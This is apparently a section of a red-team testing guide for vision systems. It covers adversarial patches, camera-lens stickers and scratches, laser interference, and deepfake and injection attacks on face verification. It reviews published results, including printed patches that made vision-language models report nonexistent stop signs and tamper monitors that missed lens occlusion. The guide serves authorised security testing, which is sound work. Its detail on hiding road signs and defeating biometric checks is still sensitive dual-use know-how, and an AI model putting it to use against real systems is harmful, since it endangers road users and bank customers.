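
### Patches for a model the team cannot inspect

A team without white-box access can optimise one patch against several surrogate models at once, hoping that a patch that fools them all will also fool the target. Zhu and colleagues optimised a patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD. SSD's mAP was 32.1 per cent with the patch and 56.2 per cent with random noise of the same size. This is a substantial transfer effect, but all three are well-known research detectors, and a commercial sign reader may have much less in common with them.

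### Origins of the method

Researchers developed this method between 2016 and 2019. According to Bagley and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues introduced the smoothness and printability terms in their 2016 work on spectacle frames. Athalye and colleagues developed EOT and used it on a 3D-printed turtle, and Brown and colleagues used it to make the first adversarial patches. In 2019 Thys and colleagues combined these techniques in a cardboard patch that hid the person holding it from a detector. Xu and colleagues then moved the pattern to a T-shirt and simulated the wrinkles in the cloth.

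The method has lasted better than the original patterns. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the printed glasses did not fool later face-recognition models. Liang and colleagues used photographs of people in adversarial shirts as ordinary test images, because shirts made for older detectors had no effect on any of the eleven newer models. If a red team downloads a famous patch and it fails, the team has therefore learned very little about its target.

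### Printing and mounting

To find out which colours the printer and camera can reproduce, the team prints a chart of colour squares with the printer, ink and paper it will use for the patch. It photographs the chart with the target's camera, or the closest equivalent it can get, and compares the photograph with the original file. The reproducible colours become the printable colours in the formula. If the team changes the paper, it has to repeat the calibration.

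Even an expensive printer doesn't reproduce a digital patch exactly. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used a printer that costs about $35,000 and found that 99.34 per cent of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That percentage overstates the effect of printing, because 78.26 per cent of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the differences is more informative. The largest difference averaged 221 brightness levels for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs.

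Matt paper is usually better, since reflections on glossy paper can hide the pattern. The team should mount a road sign patch on a flat, rigid backing and mark its position on the sign, so that it goes back in the same place after every control run. Glasses have to fit each volunteer, or the pattern will sit at a different height on each face. Photographs of the colour chart at the start and end of each day will show fading and changes in the camera's settings.

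A test needs more than one printed patch. Testing several copies of the same file shows how much the results vary with printing and mounting, and testing patches optimised from different random starts shows how much they depend on chance in the optimisation. If the budget allows six prints, two copies each of three patches are probably more useful than six copies of one, because copies of a single patch can't show whether another patch would work.

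Bagley and colleagues avoided much of this work by showing the patches on a flat screen and using life-sized cardboard cut-outs in place of people, so neither the printing nor the pose could vary between patches. This is a good way to choose the best of several candidates, but it can't replace the final test, because a screen emits light rather than reflecting it as paper does, and cut-outs don't move as people do.

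### Fixing the patch before scoring

Suppose a team prints 20 patches that each work 10 per cent of the time and tries each one ten times. The chance that at least one patch will succeed three or more times is 77 per cent. If the team reports that patch's result, it will claim a success rate of at least 30 per cent for a patch whose true rate is 10 per cent. To avoid this, the team can use the first trials to choose a patch, store its file and a signed-off print, and then report only the results of new trials. The patch's position, the threshold for success and the software version also need to be chosen and recorded before the new trials.

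A real attacker may keep adjusting a patch on site. A team can test this too, by allowing a fixed time for adjustment, then freezing the patch and scoring it. It then reports the adjustment time as part of the effort the attack requires. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that EOT and the two penalty terms improve how people generate patches but do not solve the problem of evaluating them.

### Controls

A car may miss a patched stop sign for reasons unrelated to the patch's pattern. Testers can use four controls to distinguish the possible causes.

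| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No patch | The system fails in this scene anyway |
| Blank patch of equal size | Covering part of the object is enough |
| Random pattern of equal size | Any busy, colourful pattern is enough |
| Patch made for another target | Any optimised pattern is enough |

The blank patch matters most when the attack covers something that the model needs, such as a digit on a speed-limit sign. Its colour also matters. Zhu and colleagues pasted several kinds of patch into photographs from COCO, a standard collection, and averaged the mAP of three detectors. The average was 54.2 per cent with a grey patch, 50.5 with a white one, 56.3 with random noise and 28.3 with their attack. The attack lowered the mAP by 22 points compared with white and by 28 compared with noise. They give no figure for photographs without a patch, so the effect of merely covering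 part of the object remains unknown.

To make the random pattern, the team can cut its own patch into squares and shuffle them. This keeps the colours and the overall brightness but destroys the larger structure.

A patch made for another target is the most demanding control, since it comes from the same optimiser and looks much the same. If the sign reader is being tested with a patch meant to make the car show 80 for a 30 sign, the control could be a patch meant to make it show 100. For the face service, the control could be glasses made to impersonate a different victim. If those glasses also open the account, the service may be accepting almost anyone who wears strange glasses, which is a serious but different fault. However, adversarial patterns sometimes transfer between targets, so an effect from this control needs careful interpretation.

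Testers can allow for the effect of a blank patch in two ways. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 people without a patch, 60 with a grey patch and 20 with the attack. The attack gain, meaning the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it, is 70 points. Covering the person accounts for 30 of those points and the pattern for the other 40. Liang and colleagues instead count only the images in which the model still finds the person behind the grey patch. If the 20 people found despite the attack are all among those 60, the attack defeated 40 of 60, or 67 per cent. The 40 points measure how much an attacker gains over a sheet of grey card, while the 67 per cent is how often the pattern works where grey card would not. A report can use either figure if it says which one it uses.

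In a physical test, the team should run the control and attack patches in random order. If it runs all the blank patches in the morning and all the attacks in the afternoon, it can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the change in sunlight. Ideally, the person who judges each run doesn't know which patch was on the sign.

### Results for person detection

Yan and colleagues report one of the more systematic recent tests with printed patches. Volunteers wore a patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera and at angles of −30, 0 and 30 degrees, with 20 runs for each combination, or 180 in total. The attack worked best from straight ahead at 1 to 1.5 metres. They present the success rates only in a chart. Their only physical control was the same scene without a patch, so some of the success may come from covering the chest. Most surveillance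 cameras are much further away than the 1.5 metres they describe as typical of far-range surveillance, and a driver who first detects a pedestrian at that distance has no time to brake.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers more conditions but with fewer images of each. The experimenters photographed 30 types of patch with one iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from many angles. The 540 frames come to 18 per type of patch, or little more than one for each of the 15 combinations of distance and light, even before counting changes of angle. The experiment is more useful for its results on defences. One filter that worked well on digital images wrongly identified people as patches, which caused detection errors. If a system includes such a filter, the runs without a patch also test the filter.

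Liang and colleagues' comparison is broader still, but they pasted every patch into image files. Counting only images that the model had handled correctly with the grey patch, their attacks defeated the detectors in 18 to 78 per cent of cases and the vision-language models in 9 to 58 per cent. A newer type of model is therefore not necessarily more resistant, although how far these rates would fall with printed patches is unknown.

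### Results for driving

Biton and colleagues measured how much printing weakens a patch attack. They made patches for five objects, including a stop sign and a model car, and tested two attacks, each on a different detector. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. At a common detection threshold of 0.5, the digital patches hid the object in two of ten cases and the printed ones in none. The researchers used a software library's default settings, so a team that calibrated its colours and chose its transformations carefully might have lost less of the effect.

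They solved this by optimising the patch in the physical scene. A projector casts a pattern onto the object, a camera photographs the result, and the software adjusts the pattern and projects it again. The photographs include any colour errors, so the optimiser can work around them. The results below are for one of the attacks, against the detector YOLOv3. Where two lenses were used, the score is the higher of the two.

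| Object | Printed, one lens | Projected, one lens | Printed, two lenses | Projected, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

With one lens, the projected patch hid all four objects at a threshold of 0.5, but the car and the cup became detectable again with two lenses. A slightly different viewpoint undid much of the attack, which suggests it would be less reliable against a moving car. Outdoors, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a real parked car by the last step of the optimisation, and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign.

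The researchers compared the projected pattern with no projection and report no test with plain white light. A bright projector could wash out an object whatever the pattern. Glare seems an unlikely explanation for the stop sign, because the pattern that completely hid it from YOLOv3 caused no loss of confidence in three other detectors, and glare would probably have affected at least one of them. The evidence for the other objects is mixed, so a red team should run the white-light control.

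Guo and colleagues tested vision-language models that describe a road scene and suggest what the driver should do. They tried to make the models report a stop sign that wasn't there. They optimised the patches on three open image models and put them in places where an advertisement might hang. For the physical test, they chose ten scenes, printed a patch for each and photographed it in place.

| Model | Patch pasted into the photograph | Printed patch |
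|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Across the four models, printing reduced the successes from 15 of 40 to 8 of 40. Two rival methods had two successes and none with printed patches, so hanging just any printed pattern in the scene was not enough. But with only ten scenes, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the intended one, and people should check at least a sample of such judgements. The targets were general-purpose models that answered questions about still photographs, and none was driving a car. They dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

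### Results for face recognition

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the patch on a smartphone held near the attacker's mouth instead of printing it. They optimised the pattern on three open face-recognition models, then tested it on a commercial camera without inside information about how it worked. The goal was dodging, so an attempt succeeded if the camera failed to identify an enrolled person correctly.

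Five volunteers each tried five personal patches five times, giving 125 trials for each method. The attack succeeded in 56 per cent of trials with the smoothness term and 48 per cent without it. The researchers had expected the term to matter less on a screen, where no printer blurs the pattern. The difference is ten trials among five people and could easily be chance.

They state that the camera still recognised people who held up a black, white or random screen, but they give no counts. Three older patterns shown on the same kind of screen offer a rough substitute, having succeeded in 24 to 28 per cent of trials. If the volunteers held the phone in the same way each time, covering the mouth can hardly explain more than about 24 percentage points of the new pattern's success rate, which leaves about 30 points attributable to the new pattern itself. They also give no results for individual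 volunteers, so the average may hide large differences between people.

A bank is more concerned about impersonation, so the test for the face-verification service should use the impersonation loss and pair each volunteer impostor with a volunteer victim. Impostors should first try without glasses, then with plain frames of the same shape, then with frames made for another victim, and finally with frames made for their paired victim. The team should log which check stopped each attempt. If the liveness check rejects every pair of printed glasses, the experiment has not tested the face matcher behind it.

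### How demonstrations mislead

A video of a car ignoring a stop sign proves that an attack can work once, but not how often it works, which can depend on the scene chosen for the test. In *MAGIC*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Xing, Chung and colleagues placed the same computer-generated images in photographs of different streets. A detector identified one of the images as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one street but did not react to it at all in another.

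Their own attack uses language models to design a patch for a particular scene, choose where to put it, test it on the detector and revise it if it fails. It reached average success rates of 79 to 91 per cent in six digital scenes. Because the system had already tried each patch in the same photograph, those rates measure how often the search finds a working patch for a given photograph, not how often the finished patch would work on another day. The physical evidence consists of pictures from two places.

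Zhu and colleagues likewise support their digital measurements with pictures of printed patches on vehicles and people. They say success rates in the physical world were consistently high but don't give the number of attempts. Such pictures show that the effect can survive printing, but they can't be used to compare two attacks or two cars.

A short video can mislead even when nothing in it is faked. A camera that records 30 frames a second captures 600 frames during a 20-second approach to a sign. If the detector misses the sign in only 45 consecutive frames, those frames make a convincing 1.5-second clip, although the detector found the sign in 92.5 per cent of the frames. Frames from the same approach are also not independent, so all 600 count as one trial.

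Using a single camera causes a similar problem, because image processors differ between cameras. A team testing one car model can accept this, but a team that wants to draw conclusions about sign readers in general needs to test with different cameras.

The best protection is to keep the full footage of every run, including the controls and failures. If the owner wants a video for the board, the team can show a typical run next to one with the blank patch.

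## Testing the camera lens and the light path

A mark on the lens affects every image the camera takes, so the attacker cannot fit it to one sign or one background the way they can with a printed patch. The mark also stays in the same place in the image while a sign grows and moves towards the edge as the car approaches, so the mark may cover the sign in some frames and miss it in others.

The mark is also blurred, because a camera focused on the road cannot focus on something a few millimetres from its lens. A small opaque dot there blocks only part of the light from the scene behind it, so it appears in the image as a faint, soft-edged spot. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, found that shrinking the dot below a certain size makes the spot more transparent but no smaller. The attacker can therefore use only a few soft blobs of colour, not the fine detail of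 a printed patch.

Finally, the attacker has to reach the camera. The example scope for the sign reader allows this while the car is parked. An applicant to the face-verification service can put anything on the phone's lens, but injecting a fake video would usually be more useful. Lens attacks matter more for face cameras that strangers can touch but not control, such as those at passport gates.

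Patterned contact lenses need a separate test. Iris recognition identifies people by the texture of the coloured part of the eye, and an attacker can wear a printed contact lens to hide or imitate that texture. This is a presentation attack because the camera's own optics do not change.

### Camera stickers

Li and colleagues printed coloured dots on transparent film with an office laser printer and put the film over a camera lens. They wanted to make a classifier, which gives one label to the whole image, mistake every object of one kind for something else, such as every keyboard for a computer mouse. They attacked ResNet-50, a standard research model whose weights they had.

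They modelled each dot by mixing its colour into the photograph, a calculation called alpha blending:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × γ

α = α<sub>max</sub> × exp(−d<sup>β</sup>), with d = (distance from the dot's centre)² ÷ r²

Here γ is the dot's colour, α its opacity at that pixel, α<sub>max</sub> its opacity at the centre, r its radius and β the sharpness of its edge. With α<sub>max</sub> at 0.3 and β at 1, a dark dot of brightness 50 lowers a pixel's brightness from 200 to 155 at the dot's centre. One radius from the centre, the brightness falls to 183, and two radii away it falls to about 199.

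Many settings of this formula describe dots that nobody can print. When the researchers did not restrict the optimiser, it found a pattern that made the model classify street signs as "projector" with a success rate of 83 per cent, but it needed colours and opacity that a transparent sticker cannot produce. They therefore fixed the camera in place, photographed a scene with and without a real dot, and adjusted the formula until it reproduced the dot as closely as possible. They did this for 50 dots to find one set of values for opacity, radius and edge. They also printed 50 colours to measure how the printer and camera changed them, and kept ten for the attack.

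That left only the position and colour of each dot to choose. The software laid a 45-by-45 grid over the image and tried the first dot at every grid point in all ten colours, which makes 20,250 options. It kept the best one, did the same for the other dots, and repeated the cycle until the result stopped improving. It then fine-tuned the positions.

For the physical test, the researchers printed six-dot stickers and filmed each object from several angles and distances. Each of the five videos had 1,000 frames. For the digital tests, they applied simulated six-dot stickers to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

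| Object and target label | Video frames with target label | Frames labelled correctly | Frames with another label | Target label in digital test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as mouse | 548 | 271 | 181 | 36% |
| Keyboard as space bar | 522 | 320 | 158 | Not reported |
| Street sign as guitar pick | 605 | 194 | 201 | 34% |
| Street sign as envelope | 525 | 222 | 253 | Not reported |
| Coffee mug as candle | 427 | 330 | 243 | Not reported |

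The physical success rates are higher than the digital ones, whereas patches usually become less effective when printed. This is probably because the digital tests covered many different keyboards and signs, while each video showed a single object. The 49.6 per cent figure in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots, not from tests of the printed stickers.

The paper reports no video shot through a clean lens or through random dots. Even without an attack, the classifier labelled only 64 per cent of the street-sign photographs correctly, so the stickers may not have caused every error in the videos. Li and colleagues argue that random damage would not produce the chosen label so often. The argument is convincing for "guitar pick", which the classifier almost never gave to unaltered photographs of street signs. It is less convincing for "space bar", because every keyboard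 has one, so the classifier might choose that label through a clean lens too. The best target label for a test is one that never appears in video shot through a clean lens.

### Hiding stop signs and nothing else

Systems that read road signs use object detectors rather than classifiers. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) designed a lens patch of eight blurred ovals to hide stop signs from a detector. Their loss function also penalised changes in the detector's confidence about other objects, since a car that missed everything would arouse suspicion. They put the printed patch on a webcam, filmed driving videos on a computer screen and ran YOLOv5 on the footage. For comparison, they tested two plain coloured films and a patch with eight randomly placed ovals.

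| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random patch | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

With the optimised patch, the detector missed 42.27 per cent of stop signs but still found nearly 80 per cent of the other objects. The random patch hid about half as many stop signs, so the optimisation accounts for about 22 of the 42 percentage points. The optimisation added only 2 points to the losses among other objects, which shows that the attack was selective. But the comparison seems to rest on one random patch, and another arrangement of ovals might have hidden more or fewer signs.

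A computer screen also lacks the sun, glare and headlights of a real road. In most scenes the detector found the stop sign, but very late. The percentage of missed signs does not measure this delay, so a road test should record how far away the sign is when the car first detects it.

The same researchers put plain films over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. A red film hid a stop sign from the car, and a cyan film made the car display a red traffic light as green. The researchers do not say how many attempts this took. Plain films need no optimisation, so they make a good first test, but the detector results suggest that they would also stop the car from detecting many other objects, and that the car ought to notice.

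Later work also simplified optimised patches. In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023) replaced the ovals with a single translucent strip and optimised it without access to the model's weights. They report a success rate of 88.31 per cent outdoors with equipment that cost less than $7, which the attacker in the example scope could easily afford.

### Scratches and headlights

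He and colleagues used scratches in the glass to attack models that estimate distance from a single image. When a bright light hits a scratch, a streak appears across the image. They described each scratch by its angle and its distance from the centre of the glass. The streak runs along the line of the scratch and is brightest near the light source. Its length depends mainly on how far out of focus the scratch is. When the light comes from another car's headlights, the streak follows that car through the image.

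For each short driving sequence, the software tried 100 pairs of scratches and kept the pair that most changed the other car's estimated distance. The researchers measured the change as a shift in relative error:

shift = (estimate with scratch − estimate without scratch) ÷ true distance

If a car is 20 metres away and the estimate falls from 21 to 15 metres, the shift is −30 per cent. These are the average shifts at night in the digital tests:

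| Model | Random scratches | Optimised to look closer | Optimised to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The table probably exaggerates the benefit of optimisation. Positive and negative shifts from random scratches can cancel in an average, so a single random scratch may do more harm than the first column suggests. The optimised scratches were also the best of 100 tries on the same frames used to calculate the result. He and colleagues therefore tested scratches on new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, where the scratches kept between 24 and 92 per cent of their effect. That range is a better guide to what an attacker could expect, because nobody can engrave a new scratch for each car.

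The physical test's design is worth copying. The researchers mounted two cameras one above the other, put a transparent cover in front of each, and engraved one cover by hand. They then compared the two distance estimates as a car approached. They repeated the comparison with two clean covers to measure the difference between the cameras, which was at most about 1.5 per cent by day and up to 5.7 per cent at night. With the engraved cover but the car's lights off, the average shift was no more than 1.6 per cent.

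With light on the scratch, the effect was strongest when the car was 15 to 30 metres away. In one daytime run, the estimated distance rose from about 20 metres to 26. The physical tests did not include random scratches, so they mainly show that a scratch and a light together cause errors. There is some evidence that the scratch's design also mattered, because in daylight one detector's distance estimates rose or fell as each scratch was meant to make them.

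Very bright light can spoil the comparison. When a car's headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the scratched camera lost the car in every frame, while the clean one lost it in 6.1 per cent. With high beams, both cameras lost the car in every frame, so that run can't be used to measure the scratch's effect.

The error also occurred in a commercial stereo camera, even though it calculates distance from two views. After the researchers scratched the cover over one lens, the camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away.

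They also retrained md4all on images with simulated scratches and then optimised new scratches against the retrained model. The "closer" shift at night was −33.5 per cent, slightly worse than before retraining. A retest after a repair therefore needs newly optimised marks, since the old ones might fail against a model that is still vulnerable.

These results don't transfer directly to the sign reader, because none of the models read signs and the researchers did not test cameras behind a windscreen. In their calculations, increasing the scratch's distance from the lens opening from 13 to 20 millimetres shortened the streak by 35 per cent. A windscreen is also curved and coated, so the team would have to photograph real streaks through the car's own glass first.

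### Flare and laser interference

An attacker can create flare by shining a light into the camera, without touching it. In a 2025 attack that He and colleagues describe, Zhang and colleagues took flares from a library of ready-made images and optimised their position on a traffic sign.

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row, so an attacker can colour a stripe of the image by pulsing a laser in time with the shutter. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined such a stripe with a printed patch. The patch is designed to fool the detector only when the stripe crosses it, so the attacker can choose which passing car to affect.

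The researchers optimised the patch and the laser settings together. They also measured how the lens scattered the laser light by photographing a black cloth with the laser on and off. In digital tests, a method that optimised only the patch succeeded 15.2 per cent of the time. Optimising the laser as well raised this to 41.8 per cent, and adding the measured scatter brought a larger gain, to 94.4 per cent.

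In physical tests with a moving car, the paper reports a success rate of 91.9 per cent with the laser 50 metres from the car. The patch was only 1 to 15 metres from the car, and in a stationary test it had practically no effect beyond 12 metres. At 50 km/h a car needs roughly 14 metres just to brake on a dry road, so hiding a stop sign only in the last 15 metres may be too late to matter.

The success rate also counts only the best 50 consecutive frames in a video of about 300. One attack was meant to make the detector Faster R-CNN report a stop sign that did not exist. It scored 50 per cent over the best 50 frames, 25 per cent over the best 100 and 16.7 per cent over the best 150. Each figure represents 25 successful frames, or less than a second of video. In a separate test at different speeds, Liu and colleagues counted every valid frame. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the success rate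 fell from 100 to 84 per cent for hiding a sign and from 85 to 52 per cent for creating one.

Results also varied by camera, even though the researchers optimised a separate patch for each one. An attack that made YOLOv3 report a false stop sign had a success rate of 92 per cent with a webcam and 23 per cent with an iPhone.

A green laser stripe can hide a red stop sign by destroying its colour, whatever the patch looks like. Testers therefore need four kinds of run: no attack, the patch alone, the laser alone, and both together. Liu and colleagues used up to 70 milliwatts in their moving tests, but a continuous class 2 laser may emit no more than 1 milliwatt. The example scope excludes lasers, and a team that includes them needs the safety arrangements described earlier.

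### Separating an attack from ordinary damage

Lenses get dirty and scratched in normal use. If random marks cause as many failures as crafted ones, the owner needs better cleaning and fault warnings, and a defence against adversarial patterns would not help much.

| On the glass | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary errors |
| Blank transparent film | The effect of the film under a sticker |
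| Random marks with the same number, area, colours and opacity | The effect of any damage of that size |
| The crafted sticker turned upside down | The same marks in the wrong places |
| Dirt, water, scratches and cracks, each at several levels | How the attack compares with wear |
| The crafted mark | The attack |

The team needs more than one random sticker for comparison, because some arrangements do more harm than others. With 19 random stickers, it can rank them and the crafted sticker by failure rate. If the crafted sticker were no better than the rest, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. For scratches, the team also needs runs with the light source off.

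Simulations help the team decide which levels of damage to reproduce on real glass. In *Occluded nuScenes*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) added dirt, water blur, scratches and haze to a large collection of driving images. The performance of three perception models fell by 14 to 28 per cent, but each model did a different task, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

Their measurements also show that the same opacity setting changes the image more for some effects than for others. They compared clean and altered images on a scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. At an opacity setting of 0.2, dirt lowered the similarity by 0.73, while water blur lowered it by only 0.29. To compare a crafted mark with dirt, the team should therefore match the measured change in the image rather than the opacity setting. The simulated scratches look the same in any light, so they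 cannot stand in for scratches that affect the image only when a headlight hits them.

A cracked lens can cause larger errors than a dirty one. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) tested the kind of software a warehouse robot uses to track its camera's position while building a map. The tests simulated dirt with 15 to 150 particles and cracks with increasing impact forces. In an indoor test, the position error of one program, ORB-SLAM3, was 1 centimetre with a clean lens, 6 with the heaviest dirt and 17 with the worst crack. The error of another program, DROID-SLAM, hardly changed, but it was already 11 centimetres with a clean lens.

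Hefny and colleagues also search automatically for the level of dirt at which a system fails. If a system passes with 15 particles and fails with 150, the software tests a level halfway between and keeps halving the gap. This requires far fewer runs but assumes that more dirt is always worse. In their results, a third program had a larger error with 80 particles than with 150, probably because the position of the dirt in the image also matters. Testing a few extra levels and several random arrangements of dirt would reveal such cases.

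For faults beyond dirt and cracks, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a free toolkit that simulates 41 camera faults at four levels of severity. The toolkit labels every frame with the fault's type and severity, so testers can check whether a car's fault warning came at the right time.

### Testing the camera's own fault detection

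Many cars warn the driver when something blocks the camera. A lens attack is most dangerous when it fools the sign reader without setting off this warning, so in every run the team should record whether the attack fooled the sign reader and whether the warning appeared.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes software for surveillance cameras that compares the brightness and texture of each frame with recent clean frames. The software raises an alarm if the texture largely disappears while the brightness changes moderately, or if the whole scene changes abruptly. In controlled tests of these two cases, it detected 93.8 per cent of covered lenses but only 71.3 per cent of all events.

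On a public video collection with covered, defocused and moved cameras, the monitor detected only 2.8 per cent of tampered frames from one camera and 2.1 per cent from another. It raised alarms on a larger share of the normal frames, 4.9 and 3.9 per cent respectively. The monitor was not built to detect most of this tampering. Ma and colleagues also exclude small partial covers from its intended use, and camera stickers and translucent patches fit that description.

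In a separate test on 9.09 hours of normal video, the monitor raised no false alarms. With so little video, though, the true rate could still be as high as 0.33 an hour, or almost eight a day.

A trained detector did better, but it failed when the researchers moved it to another camera. On frames recorded on later days by the camera used for training, it found 89 per cent of the tampered frames and raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of the normal ones. On the second camera, it found no tampering at any setting that kept false alarms at or below 5 per cent. A car maker that changes its camera supplier should therefore repeat the fault-detection tests.

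The result may also depend on whether the system is running when the mark is applied. A monitor that sets its baseline after the car starts could treat a sticker applied while the car was parked as normal. The team should apply each mark once with the system running and once with it switched off, then record whether a warning appears, how long it takes, and whether the car stops showing speed limits or keeps showing wrong ones.

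## Testing with deepfakes and other synthetic media

To test a face-verification service with synthetic media, the team chooses the kinds of fake to use and decides whether to show each one to the camera or inject it. The team then makes each fake to impersonate a particular victim and checks its quality. Finally, it runs the fakes and genuine users through the same service and scores both groups.

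### Choosing the attack species

An attack species is one class of fake made by one method. Five are common in tests of face verification.

| Species | What the service sees | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A genuine recording of the victim | Footage of the victim |
| Face swap | The attacker's moving head with the victim's face | Photographs of the victim and a live performance |
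| Reenactment | A photograph of the victim that copies the attacker's movements | One or more photographs |
| Morph | A blend of two faces | Photographs of both people |
| Avatar | An animated 3D model of the victim's head | Photographs and modelling software |

*Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) also lists wholly synthetic faces. Because these faces belong to no real person, an attacker can use them with a forged document but not to impersonate an existing customer.

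Each type of attack tests a different part of the service. A replay usually fails if the service asks for random actions, because the victim's recorded movements don't match the requests. A morph is most dangerous in the photograph on an identity document. If the blended picture closely enough resembles both the document holder and the impostor, the impostor can show their own face to the camera, and a liveness check won't detect the attack because the face is real.

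Two face-swapping apps should count as two species. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), the biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers compared two such apps. The output of one matched the target video in every frame. The other looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the subject's movements in real time, and none of its frames matched. If a service accepted 30 of 100 attempts with the first app and none of 100 with the second, the pooled rate of 15 per cent would understate the first app's success rate and overstate the second's.

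The example scope for the face service already includes replayed video and face swaps. An owner worried about doctored passport photographs would add morphs.

### Presentation or injection

A camera pointed at a fake on a tablet also picks up the tablet's edges, reflections and pixels. Carta, who runs a French testing laboratory, argues that the best liveness detectors now recognise screens easily. A team that only holds up screens may therefore be testing an attack that a competent criminal would avoid. Presentation attacks, such as holding up a screen, still belong in the test because less skilled attackers can use them.

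Attackers can inject media into the camera feed before the app receives it, inside the app or device, or between the app and the remote service. Chris Allgrove of the laboratory Ingenium Biometrics told the same conference session as Schuckers that suppliers disagree about which of these points they are responsible for. The team should ask the owner who defends each point, because an attack may succeed where each supplier thought another was responsible.

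Test results can depend on the platform tested. Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing* describes more than 110 attacks of 13 types on the verification company Incode. None got past the mobile flows. Injection attacks succeeded repeatedly in the browser version until Incode fixed the problems, and a retest then found no bypass. Testing only on phones would have missed this weakness.

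### Pairing each fake with a target

Each fake must target a specific consenting volunteer whose document photograph is in the test copy of the service. The team makes the fake only from everyday pictures that the scope allows.

The impostor first tries to pass as the target with their own face, before using a fake. If the service accepts them, the face matcher already matches the two people, and a later success with a face swap would be weak evidence that the swap worked. The target also goes through verification normally to confirm that the enrolment works.

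The team then uses the same pairs for every type of synthetic media. Otherwise, a difference in results between face swaps and avatars might come from the people involved. The team should also vary the order in which it tests the types and reset the test account between sessions, since many services lock an account or apply stricter checks after repeated failures.

### Checking the fakes first

Testing with poor fakes can make a service look more secure than it is. Schuckers said the group began studying face-swap apps after finding that most of the material in existing benchmark datasets did not match the person it was supposed to imitate. Suppose 70 of 100 face swaps don't resemble their targets, and the service rejects all 70 but accepts 6 of the other 30. The team would report an attack success rate of 6 per cent, but an attacker who discards the poor fakes would succeed 20 per cent of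 the time.

Four checks catch most of these problems:

1. **Likeness.** An independent face matcher compares frames of the fake with the target's reference photograph. The scores should fall within the range that the target's own selfies reach.
2. **Movement.** The fake turns, blinks and speaks without tearing or lagging behind the performer.
3. **Format.** Resolution, frame rate and compression resemble those of genuine video from the same type of device.
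4. **Delivery.** The server's log confirms that the video arrived. A black screen that the service rejects is a broken test.

The first check should use a different matcher from the one inside the service. Otherwise the team would select fakes that the service already accepts, using information that an outsider lacks. The team also sets the pass marks before it sees any results. It reports how many fakes it discarded, because a real attacker would have to make and discard them too.

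Small differences in quality can affect detection even with simple fakes. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested software on 1,417 pictures of people holding up a printed photograph or a tablet, then cropped out the frame and hands and tested it again. With the threshold set to reject 1 per cent of genuine images, one of Idemia's algorithms missed none of the original attacks and 2.8 per cent of the cropped ones. An algorithm from Kakao Brain missed 0.1 per cent of the originals and 3.1 per cent of the cropped ones. Presumably the visible hands and edges had helped both algorithms detect the attacks.

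A fake from last year's generator can pass all four checks and still carry traces that detectors have since been trained to recognise. The team should therefore make its fakes with current tools and record each tool's version and date. It should also keep some fakes back from the supplier for the retest, because the supplier may train the detector on any it receives. Ngan and colleagues took a similar precaution in their evaluation for NIST, withholding the descriptions of six of their nine attack types to discourage developers from tuning their software to them.

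### Running genuine users alongside

A service could stop every deepfake by rejecting everyone, so the test also includes genuine volunteers. They use the same devices, software version and instructions as the impostors, during the same period.

Laboratories count errors in two ways, per attempt and per user. *Letter of Confirmation* (2025), from the Australian testing laboratory BixeLab, reports one error in 50 genuine attempts with FaceTec's software, a rate of 2 per cent. The user then passed on a retry, so BixeLab also reports an error rate of 0 per cent per user. Biometric Update's *HyperVerge passes BixeLab IAD and Level 3 PAD evaluations* describes another BixeLab test, in which the gap was wider. HyperVerge's software wrongly flagged 4 per cent of genuine transactions, but every genuine user eventually passed.

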